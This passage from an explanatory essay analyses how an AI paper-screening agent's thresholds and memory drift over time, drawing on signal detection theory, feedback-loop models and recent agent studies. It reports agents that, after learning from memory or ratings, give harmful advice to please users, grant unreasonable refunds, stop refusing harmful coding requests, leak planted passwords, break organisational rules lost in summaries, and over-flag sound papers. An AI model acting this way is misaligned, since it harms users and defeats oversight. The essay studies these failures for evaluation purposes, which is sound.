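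A publisher could build a similar scale for flaws that come in degrees, for example by giving the agent versions of a paper with 100%, 75% and 50% of the sample its claim requires. It is much less obvious how to do this for a weak theoretical argument. Even a good scale has limited use beyond its own test, since the thresholds Dong and colleagues measured did not consistently predict the same models' thresholds on other tests.

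### Unequal spread, few papers and disputed verdicts

The formulas assume that flawed and sound papers have the same spread of evidence. If they don't, d' changes even when only the threshold has moved. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small language models answering factual questions and found that it failed in all 42 conditions. The spread for wrong answers was roughly 0.5 to 0.85 times the spread for right ones. The assumption may also fail for paper reviews, though the study tested only factual questions.

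The error could make an agent that has only become more lax look as if its judgement had improved. Suppose the spread for sound papers is 0.6 times the spread for flawed ones, and the agent raises its threshold until F falls from 0.20 to 0.085. H would fall to about 0.58, and the usual formula would give a d' of 1.58, up from 1.37, although the agent had learned nothing.

Yes-or-no verdicts cannot reveal the problem, so the publisher can ask the agent to rate each paper, say from 1 (surely sound) to 6 (surely flawed), and calculate H and F at each possible cut-off. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed paper gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one. If the assumption holds, the area is about 0.83 at release and 0.92 for biology in month six. The publisher should keep the agent's settings the same throughout, because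 Cacioli found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifted both sensitivity and threshold.

Small samples also make these measures imprecise. With 50 flawed and 50 sound papers per field, a d' of 1.37 has a margin of error of about 0.54 either way. The margin for c is half as large, because d' is the difference between two z-scores and the formula for c halves their sum. Sensitivity therefore has to change twice as much as the threshold before a test can detect the change, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't claim that sensitivity stayed the same in their experiment. In a very small test, the agent may catch every flawed paper, which makes z(H) infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of flawed and sound papers, before calculating the rates.

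Any mistakes in the answer key also distort both measures. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of one model's false alarms by hand and judged 41 plainly wrong. Eight were defensible under a stricter reading, and one probably exposed an error in the key. Only one person made these judgements, but seven of the 20 flags for logical errors were defensible, compared with none of the 21 for arithmetic or algebra. Disputed verdicts may also cluster in fields where identifying a flaw takes more interpretation. If a tenth of the "sound" psychology papers are arguably flawed and the agent flags 70% of those, its measured F rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and its d' drops to 1.20, so the agent looks both less discerning and stricter than it is.

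### When the threshold ought to move

In the table, the biology agent that learned and the agent that stopped objecting to unreported hypotheses both have an accuracy of 87%. Per 1,000 papers, the second agent misses 20 more flawed papers than it did at release but wrongly flags about 104 fewer sound ones, so it makes fewer errors in total. The change is for the worse if a missed flaw harms the publisher more than about five times as much as a false alarm. By the same reasoning, the stricter threshold in psychology would be an improvement only if a missed flaw did more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

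Leniency improved balanced accuracy in the main experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri. One model initially reported errors in 69% of correct solutions. The earlier exchange reduced its false alarm rate by 6.5 percentage points, while the share of real errors it caught fell by only 1.2 points. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, those models raised far fewer false alarms even without the earlier exchange. The exchange still shifted their threshold towards leniency, but it no longer improved balanced accuracy.

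If the equal-spread assumption holds, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

c = ln[ ((1 − q) / q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed flaw) ] / d'

When a human editor reads every flagged paper, a false alarm only wastes some reading time, so a low threshold makes sense. Radiologists have worked this way, first marking anything suspicious and then re-examining the marked images more strictly. If the agent rejects papers by itself, false alarms do more harm and the threshold should be higher.

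The formula also gives different thresholds to fields with different shares of flawed papers. Suppose a missed flaw is nine times as bad as a false alarm and the agent is as sensitive as it was at release. The threshold that minimizes total harm from errors is 0 in biology, where 10% of papers are flawed, and about −1 in psychology, where 30% are. The agent would then flag 25% of sound papers in biology and 62% in psychology. A publisher may reasonably refuse to treat careful psychologists so harshly because of their colleagues' mistakes, and accept more total harm. It should decide whether thresholds may differ by field, and how to weigh the two errors, before it sees any results, because almost any shift in threshold looks justified under some weighting.

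## How learning from its own decisions can bias an agent

A screening agent's threshold can shift without anyone intending it, because the agent's own decisions affect what it learns from. It finds flaws only in the papers it examines, editors correct only the decisions they see, and each stored verdict can influence later ones. Researchers have modeled this kind of feedback loop mathematically in policing.

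### Looking where flaws turned up before

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover. Officers discover crime only where the software has sent them, so the records partly reflect the software's earlier decisions. The paper builds on a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), who ran the program PredPol on Oakland's crime records and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. When officers' discoveries went back into the records, PredPol's predictions moved far from the estimated true rates, and it kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods.

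Ensign and colleagues explain this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. The same model fits the screening agent if it skims every paper but has time for only one thorough check a day. Suppose papers in psychology and biology are equally likely to be flawed, but the agent's record shows 6 flaws in psychology and 4 in biology. If it allots checks in proportion to these counts, the next check goes to psychology with probability 0.6. Each flaw it finds adds one to that field's count.

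One might expect the record to even out over time, but it doesn't. The next find comes from psychology with probability 0.6, making the record 7 to 4, or from biology with probability 0.4, making it 6 to 5. Psychology's expected share of the record is then:

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

Psychology's expected share stays at 0.6 after every later find too. In any single run, the share settles at a value drawn from a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which has density proportional to x⁵(1 − x)³, mean 0.6 and standard deviation about 0.15. Psychology ends up with more than three-quarters of the checks in about one run in six, and biology with more than half in about one in four. A longer record collected this way makes the early imbalance harder to shift, so starting from 60 and 40 recorded flaws would keep the share between roughly 0.5 and 0.7 in most runs.

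Every flaw the agent finds in this model is real, so it doesn't misjudge any paper. But if thorough checks sometimes flag sound papers, psychologists will on average receive 60% of those false alarms. The agent would also become stricter, as the editor fears, only if it took psychology's longer record as a sign that flaws are more common there and lowered its threshold.

Language models adjust their answers when told how common positive cases are. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares these adjustments with those of an ideal observer, who shifts the threshold by exactly the change in the log-odds. Base models, which have had no further training as assistants, shifted in the right direction but by only 6–51% of the ideal amount. After further training, models in five of six families shifted by more than the ideal amount. The models in the experiment received the rate of positive cases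 directly, whereas the screening agent would have to infer it from its notes.

### Unequal flaw rates

Ensign and colleagues prove that if one field has a higher flaw rate, it eventually receives all the checks, even when the rates are 10% and 11%. Ignoring chance variation, if each field starts with five recorded flaws, it would take more than 170 billion finds for the 11% field to account for nine-tenths of the recorded flaws. With rates of 10% and 30%, the 30% field would reach that share after about 140 finds. This should worry a publisher, since the 30% field contains only three-quarters of the flaws if both fields submit equally many papers.

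Forgetting speeds up the process, because each new find then makes up a larger share of the record. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each recorded crime a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending nearly all officers to the busier of two Oakland neighbourhoods, although a split based on the crime rates would have sent 56.7% there. An agent that prunes its old notes may speed up its own bias in a similar way.

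Reports that don't depend on the agent's checks reduce the bias but don't remove it. Suppose readers report flaws in published papers whether or not the agent checked them, and these reports count for half of the record. By the paper's formula, the 30% field would eventually get about 82% of the checks, still more than its 75% share of the flaws.

The remedy is to weight each find by one over the chance that the agent would check that field. With a record of 6 to 4, a find in psychology counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and a find in biology counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5. If a check finds a flaw with probability λ, psychology's record grows each day by an average of:

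0.6 × λ × (1/0.6) = λ

Biology's record also grows by λ, so the early lead becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total and the shares approach one half. Ensign and colleagues used a version that randomly discards some finds, keeping fewer from the area that officers visit more. When they tried it on PredPol in 300 simulated years, the predictions were very noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

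This remedy changes only what goes into the record, so a publisher could apply it to an agent bought from a vendor. The publisher would have to log each paper's chance of a thorough check and keep that chance above zero in every field. The method assumes that checks find flaws at their true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. This is a serious limitation for the screening agent because its "finds" are its own verdicts. If it wrongly flags sound psychology papers, weighting those flags will not make them correct, so someone has to verify the flags first.

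### Flaws that nobody reports back

The agent also has a *missing-label problem*, meaning that it learns the correct verdict for only some papers, and its own decisions determine which ones. Ensign and colleagues give the example of hiring software, which gets feedback only on the people an employer hired. The screening agent likewise gets feedback mainly on the papers it flagged, because those go to an editor.

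At the release rates from the previous section (it catches 70% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones), 1,000 papers with 100 flawed ones among them produce these results:

| | Agent flags the paper | Agent passes the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed papers | 70, which the editor confirms | 30, which nobody notices |
| Sound papers | 180, which the editor overturns | 720, which nobody checks |

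All 180 corrections are to papers the agent flagged but should have passed, and none of the 30 missed flaws is corrected. An agent that learns from its corrections will therefore tend to raise its threshold for flagging. Suppose it becomes as lax as it was about unreported hypotheses in the earlier example, catching only 50% of flawed papers and flagging 8.5% of sound ones. The editor now has about half as many flags to read and overturns 60% of them instead of 72%. The agent therefore seems to have improved, even though it misses more flaws.

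If the editor accepts the flags without reading them, the agent stores the 180 false alarms in memory as confirmed flaws and may become stricter instead. Both predictions follow from the arithmetic and from how the agent gets feedback, not from an experiment on AI agents.

A publisher can get some of the missing labels by having specialists check a random sample of passed papers. The weighting works as before, so if the specialists check 5% of passes, each missed flaw they find counts as 20. But 5% of 750 papers is only about 38. A sample of that size would contain one or two missed flaws on average, and none about a fifth of the time, so the publisher would need many such batches to estimate the miss rate in one field.

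### Copying earlier decisions

Even without corrections, an agent's stored decisions can influence later ones when it retrieves them. Lam and colleagues argue that errors accumulate in an evolving memory, whereas an error in a fixed collection of documents affects only the answers for which it is retrieved. Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) with three agents, all running mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about health records, one planned routes in 2,000 driving situations, and one identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks with their answers.

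Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples. The researchers then compared four rules for adding to them: add nothing, add every answer, add answers that a language model approved, or add answers that matched the known correct ones closely enough. The last rule stood in for a careful human checker.

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records: correct answers | Driving: successful routes | Network attacks: correct answers |
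| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers checked against the truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents worse than storing nothing, but the size of the harm depends on the task. Storing everything made almost no difference (0.25 points, or three samples in 1,200) to identifying attacks, which is probably the closest of the three tasks to screening papers.

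Xiong and colleagues call the underlying tendency *experience-following*. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. This doesn't prove the agent was copying, since similar questions often have similar correct answers. A second experiment with the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored routes with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, and the gap widened over time if it stored everything or relied on the language model's approval to decide what to store. So the agent's own earlier errors were making its later answers worse.

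Cleaning up the memory also depends on a reliable judge. Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor answers raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when answers were judged against the truth, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

These agents produced code, routes and attack types, whereas the screening agent decides whether a paper passes. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) studied a more similar task. It varied the recorded outcomes of retrieved cases separately from their facts. Past cases with strong facts made the current case look weaker by contrast, while recorded approvals made approval more likely.

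If the same holds for paper reviews, mistaken precedents may bias the agent more than correct ones guide it. If the agent passed a paper that hid its unsuccessful hypotheses, the recorded pass would make it more likely to pass the next such paper, and the first paper's weakness would make the next one look better by comparison. If the agent had correctly flagged the first paper, these two effects would work against each other. If it had wrongly flagged a sound psychology paper, both effects would make it more likely to flag the next one. This is inferred from the direction of the two effects, and whether it matters in practice depends on their size.

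### Whether the loop runs away

A feedback loop doesn't always run out of control. Let g be the change in the agent's new decisions for each one-point change in the mix of decisions in its memory. If g is below 1, an early imbalance fades as new decisions replace or outnumber the old ones. If something also keeps adding a bias of b points, the total settles at:

b / (1 − g)

In the urn with equal flaw rates, a field with 60% of the record produces 60% of the new finds, so g is exactly 1 and the early imbalance lasts.

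For verdicts in a single conversation, g seems to be much smaller. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested how earlier positive or negative verdicts affect a language model's next judgement, using 12 models and 84,088 calls. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. Negative histories had about 1.5 times the effect of positive ones on the same items. The effect was as large after five earlier turns as after 50.

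As a rough illustration, suppose that replacing a balanced history with one made up entirely of flags raises the chance of another flag by five points. The share of flags in the history has risen by 50 points, so g is 0.1. A constant bias of ten points would then grow to only about 11 points and level off. But g could be much larger for an agent that retrieves the most similar past cases, because Xiong and colleagues found the closest copying under those conditions. Temkit's remedy, a fresh context for each item, wouldn't help an agent designed to retrieve its old verdicts.

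Earlier verdicts can also push the next one in the opposite direction. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three language models each judged the same 30 research proposals 200 times in random order. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models showed similar patterns. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could arise without any bias, because removing a weak proposal from a fixed set of 30 makes the remaining ones slightly better on average. The rest of the gap suggests a contrast effect.

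Experiments on language models support two parts of the loop: stored answers influence later ones, and stored errors can spread. The idea that checks concentrate in one field comes from a model of policing. None of these experiments ran the whole loop, in which an agent chooses its checks, receives corrections only on what it flags and stores the results for months.

### How exposure changes people's thresholds

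People's thresholds also shift with the cases they see, even without stored precedents. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had already rated for how ethical they were. The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students and fell from a third to about 4% for the others. As unethical proposals became rare, the second group rejected more of the ambiguous ones, while the first group's standard for those stayed the same.

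Levari and colleagues found the same shift when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether dots were blue. In the dot experiments, the shift persisted when the researchers warned people about it and when they paid people to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, the shift reversed and people called fewer dots blue. This reversal resembles the editor's fear about a flaw the agent has met many times. The original shift suggests a different problem, in which a reviewer may start flagging trivial faults after authors have stopped making serious ones.

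Feedback can reverse the direction of the shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue, which replicated the earlier result. When told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both conditions, so the shift came from a change in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

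Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their errors are false alarms. The publisher's agent fits neither condition, because it gets feedback on what it flags but not on what it passes. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, this partial feedback should make a human reviewer more lenient, since the reviewer would see no errors except false alarms.

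Later evidence on people is mixed. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite work that found the shift in judgements of women's body size but not men's. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on an open-science site, lists the original paper for a new replication. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a very small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. Unlike people who get no feedback, the network favoured the common category, and it recognised only 61% of the rare cases. They trained it with correct answers to minimise its errors, which tends to produce this result, and it was far simpler than a language model. The experiment therefore shows only that learning from a sequence needn't produce the human pattern, not what the screening agent will do.

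### People who review agents' work

The people who check an agent may change as well. If the publisher's editor reads flags less carefully over the months, the agent loses its main source of corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a change among programmers who review code written by AI agents. It analyses 11,429 reviews on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents.

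The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserves more trust, they may have had too much work, or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if reviewers had only learned to trust the code, they would have approved more but inspected it just as carefully.

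This argument isn't conclusive. Reviewers write many of their comments to ask for changes, so better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. Reviewers can also reasonably spend less effort on a source that has proved reliable, and Yu and colleagues accept that some of the decline may be rational. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

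Other comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, so the agents were not just submitting smaller changes. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers probably were not becoming more lenient in general. But these results would also fit if the agents were improving, and all four main agents in the study received updates that year. When Yu and colleagues separated a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, experience was the better predictor of approval. Each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, however, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two were probably only roughly separated.

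The study is observational and has no independent measure of code quality, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who has become lax from one who has correctly learned to trust better code. Reviewers may also have changed which pull requests they chose to review, or written better instructions for the agents. To separate these explanations, researchers could periodically mix changes with known bugs into reviewers' normal work and measure whether reviewers catch fewer of the bugs as they gain experience.

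## Experiments that hold the test fixed while the agent's memory changes

The GitHub study could not separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the code they reviewed. Researchers who study AI agents have an advantage because they can copy an agent, switch off its learning and give every copy the same test. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is necessary. In that study, an agent answered the emails in one real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company. The mailbox held 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent stored its earlier exchanges and looked them up when it wrote a new reply.

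The researchers counted *violations*, meaning replies that leaked private information, made commitments the agent had no authority to make or gave harmful advice. The running total climbed over the twenty months, both for the agent with memory and for an agent with no memory that answered the same emails. Email volume was surging and the topics were becoming more sensitive as Enron approached collapse, so at least part of the rise came from input shift rather than from the agent getting worse as its memory filled.

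A running total is also a poor measure of change, because it can never fall. An agent that commits one violation in every hundred replies throughout still has a rising total. The gap between the totals for agents with memory and the agent without it is more informative, and the agents with memory consistently had more violations. But the gap could widen either because the memory had become more harmful or because the later emails gave the same memory more chances to do harm.

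### The fixed-probe protocol

Al-Tawaha and colleagues separate these explanations by keeping the test the same and changing only the memory. They use a *probe set*, a fixed collection of emails that the agent answers only as a test, and proceed as follows:

1. Clear the agent's memory, then replay the first n interactions of its work so that it builds the memory it would have had at that point.
2. Freeze the memory. This *frozen copy* of the agent can read its memory but can't write to it.
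3. Give the frozen copy the 40 probes.
4. Give the same model the same 40 probes, with the same settings but nothing in memory. This is the *memory-free control*.
5. Extend the history by 200 interactions and start again.

A language model then judges the replies. The researchers attribute a violation to memory only if the judge calls the reply with memory unsafe, the judge calls the memory-free reply to the same probe safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. The measure is:

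q(n) = (probes on which memory caused a violation after n interactions) / (all probes)

The probes and the model never change, so a trend in q(n) can't come from the incoming emails. Freezing the memory also prevents the agent from learning from the test itself.

A publisher could do the same with its screening agent by saving a copy of the memory each month and testing every copy on the same 300 papers with known verdicts. Suppose the agent's flag rate in daily work rises from 17% to 31%. If the saved copies' results stay level, the incoming papers have changed. If later copies flag more sound papers than earlier ones while the memory-free control stays level, the cause is in the memory. If the control's results also change, something else has changed, such as the vendor's underlying model.

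### How violations rose as memory grew

The researchers applied the protocol to Enron mailboxes and to two invented streams of about 4,000 emails each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. They compared eight memory designs. Four that keep a long history and search it widely reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented streams. A simple buffer that returns only the most recent items stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on Enron were lower, roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were the same.

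A wide search retrieves material that resembles the new email but belongs to someone else. In one case, the registrar's agent told a student about to graduate that she still needed 75 credits. The researchers think it had retrieved another student's 45 transfer credits and subtracted them from 120. The screening agent could make the same mistake when it searches for similar papers, attributing one psychology paper's faults to another.

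Al-Tawaha and colleagues also link higher rates to designs that return summaries instead of original text, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their plain long-term memory returns no summaries, yet its rate rose steeply. With only eight designs, it is also hard to separate the effect of summaries from that of a wide search.

To test whether the order of the emails mattered, the researchers shuffled the history before building the memory, first in blocks of 50 and then one interaction at a time. The upward trend largely persisted in both cases, although the rate for MemTree, a design that sorts memories into a tree, dropped substantially under the full shuffle. They conclude that the memory's content matters more than the order in which it arrived. This result doesn't rule out the feedback loops described in the previous section, in which early chance events have lasting effects, because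 the researchers had fixed the emails in advance and the agent's replies could not change which emails came next.

### Errors by the judge and the choice of probes

A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies, one with memory and one without. The judge and the annotator agreed in about 91% of pairs on whether memory had caused a violation. Most pairs contained no such violation, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge was right when it reported one. The annotator confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge attributed to memory. For the registrar, only 29% of these attributions were correct, which would reduce a reported rate of 0.4 to about 0.12.

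Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. They also argue that the judge's errors inflate the rates equally at every memory size and so can't create a trend, but their own audit gives reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 safe replies written without memory (4.5%) and 112 of the 678 safe replies written with it (16.5%). If having a memory makes false alarms more common, a larger memory may make them more common still. The judge sometimes mistook a student's own record, sent back to that student, for a leak, and this type of false alarm clearly depends on memory.

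The annotator's labels still support the basic comparison without relying on the judge. In the audited sample, memory roughly doubled the number of replies the annotator labeled unsafe, from 83 to 177. The steady growth with exposure is less certain on the email streams.

Failure rates also depend on the choice of probes. The researchers used a random sample of emails and a deliberately hard set, built from harmless emails on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. Rates were higher on the hard set, but both sets showed the same upward trend. A rate from the hard set doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. If only one email in 20 could cause a failure, and the hard set contained only those, a rate of 0.4 on that set would mean 0.02 across all email.

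Hard probes are still useful because they reveal change even when the test is small. At a true rate of 0.02, 40 random emails would produce less than one violation on average. A publisher could include many borderline papers in its probe set to detect a shifting threshold early, as long as it doesn't report the result as the agent's everyday error rate.

Another experiment replaced the judge with a text search. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms for agents that work on a user's own computer and keep their memory in text files. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords and keys, gave the agents 20 routine programming tasks, and searched their replies, files and logs for the strings. For each task, the agent already had its own note describing an unsafe way to do it. The researchers varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated history around the note, from none to 20,000 tokens.

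Exposed passwords became more common as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the danger. There were only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's highest rates, 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, correspond to just two and six tasks. But these results are better evidence of a trend than the email results, because a search for a planted string doesn't become stricter as memory grows. For the screening agent, they suggest that one bad note might do more harm in a full memory than in a nearly empty one.

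### Why neutral memory is a separate control

A memory-free control shows the effect of having a memory, but not whether that effect comes from the memory's content or from the extra text in the context. To separate the two, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, add a neutral memory that matches the tested one in length, format and level of detail but is irrelevant to the decision.

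An invented example shows how the three conditions work together. The publisher gives the screening agent 100 sound psychology papers three times, with different contents in memory:

| What the memory contains | Sound papers flagged, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 |
| Notes of the same length about formatting reports | 14 |
| The agent's own decisions from the past six months | 26 |

Memory adds 16 false alarms. Any memory of that length would add about four, and the past decisions account for the other 12. With only the first and last rows, the publisher might blame the past decisions for all 16, delete those decisions, and then find that new notes also raise the rate. It would miss the four that come from having any memory if it had only the last two rows.

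Dabas and colleagues tested whether an agent's memory of a user's personal habits affects unrelated professional work. They wrote 105 scenarios covering five kinds of habit and seven professional fields. In one, the memory records that the user skims novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check when merging a large product catalogue. The user's reading habits are irrelevant to this choice, and the quick check is the worse option.

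The researchers measured the share of important settings for which the agent made a worse choice with memories than without them. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Some of the worse choices with neutral memories are probably due to chance, since a model can choose differently on two identical runs. Subtracting the neutral share from the biased share removes this variation along with the effect of the extra text.

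These rates describe the worst case, because the researchers had a language model rewrite each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. To see how much depended on wording tailored to the task, they swapped biased memories between scenarios that involved the same kind of habit. The excess over neutral memory fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. More than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 therefore came from the match between the specific memory and the task.

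The drift also appeared when three widely used memory systems handled storage and retrieval. They often dropped the personal context, so a habit from private life became a general instruction. This resembles the semantic drift described in the first section.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) tested tasks that are closer to judging a paper than choosing a tool setting is. It compared agents in fresh sessions with and without memories from harmless conversations, stored as the agent's own notes or as raw transcripts. Memories of users who wanted emotional support led agents to miss mathematical errors and flawed arguments. They also raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of a user's poems from 21% to 55%. Some memories instead led agents to reject sound work. Harmless conversations can therefore produce both kinds of change the editor fears.

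### Testing before and after

A simpler design tests the agent once before it starts to learn and once afterwards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study "misevolution", in which an agent's efforts to improve itself have harmful side effects. The paper covers agents that retrained their own model, stored lessons in memory, made or adopted tools, or rearranged their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

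All the self-trained models the researchers tested became less safe. The table gives results for agents that changed their memory or workflow while practising ordinary programming. The researchers then asked these agents to write harmful code.

| What changed | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | Harmful requests that succeeded, after |
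| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory, over three rounds of practice | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which could also be the most dangerous one if the request was harmful.

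For tools, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks in a row, the second with a security risk. On average, eight models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, often by reusing a flawed tool they had made for the first. The figure covers only agents that had already made a tool, so it doesn't show how much making one changed their behaviour.

Shao and colleagues also found that agents can learn from users' ratings to do the wrong thing. They wrote 40 histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback they received. They then gave seven models a new request with one of these histories. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company. One medical agent had learned that reassurance scored well, and it advised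 a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without memory, no model did anything unsafe in these cases.

This resembles how Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, except that here the weights stayed fixed and the lesson was in the memory. The researchers wrote these histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 60% doesn't show how often real feedback contains one. The screening agent could pick up such a pattern if editors gave it better ratings on days when it flagged fewer papers.

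*MemEvoBench* (2026) separates the effect of feedback from that of a bad memory. It gave agents memories containing misleading content and tested them over three rounds. Without user feedback, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%, with no clear worsening. With biased feedback, it rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. Most of the unsafe behaviour was present from the first round, and biased feedback added to it.

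### What two time points leave open

Measuring an agent only twice doesn't show whether it changed gradually or suddenly. Shao and colleagues measured two kinds of agent repeatedly and found one of each. They tested self-trained models every 10 steps over 200 steps, and safety declined gradually. They also ran a customer-service agent with a memory for 100 rounds and gave it 10 test requests every 10 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe.

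Judging from the logs, the agent seems to have changed because it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. Testing only at the start and end would have shown that the agent had become unsafe, but the researchers would have had to search all 100 rounds for the cause. Repeated tests narrowed the search to ten. The experiment covered a single scenario with 10 test requests, so it shows that a sudden change is possible but not how common such changes are.

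Repeating the test wouldn't solve two other problems in the table above. The memory agent had no stored lessons before practice and some afterwards, and it was not tested with a neutral memory for comparison. It may have refused less often because of the lessons' content, or because any programming advice in the context makes a model more willing to write code. Rewriting the lessons would fix the problem only in the first case.

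The other problem is that every test request was harmful, so the results can't separate a loss of sensitivity from a shifted threshold. A test made up only of flawed papers has the same limitation.

One attempted remedy was to tell the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. The refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%. In the tests with misleading histories, a similar instruction reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

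### Rules lost when an agent summarises its history

An agent can also change because something has disappeared from its memory. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) is the source of the rise in broken constraints from zero to 30% that Mint's column cites. The study's 1,323 episodes cover seven experimental conditions, but this comparison uses only 189 episodes in which the agent could still see the full text and 189 in which it had a summary instead.

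In each episode, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then did a long stretch of harmless work and finally received a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's last action, for example by reading the address on the email. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After summarisation, the violation rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule broke it 47% of the time.

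Chen then had three language models judge, by majority vote, whether each of 81 summaries had kept the rule. The agents broke no rules in the 18 episodes where the summary had kept the rule, but broke them in 40% of the 63 where it had not. This is only a correlation; the summaries that lost a rule may have differed in other ways.

Chen showed by direct intervention that, at least for GLM-5.1, leaving the rule out of the summary caused the violations. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when it had the complete history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the text was not the cause.

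GLM-5.1 had looked like the most reliable agent because it wrote better summaries. When Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek, it broke rules 53% of the time. With GLM's summaries, all three agents in this comparison broke rules only 7% to 13% of the time. A publisher that tests only the model that judges papers could therefore miss a problem in the model that summarises its notes.

Summarising raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not deleting a production database. Models often follow general rules without being told to, but an organisation's own rules exist only in the text it supplies. After summarising its notes, the screening agent would probably still recognise fabricated data, but it might lose the publisher's instruction not to flag qualitative psychology studies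 for small samples. It would then flag more psychology papers that are sound, and an investigator could search its memory for a biased note without finding one.

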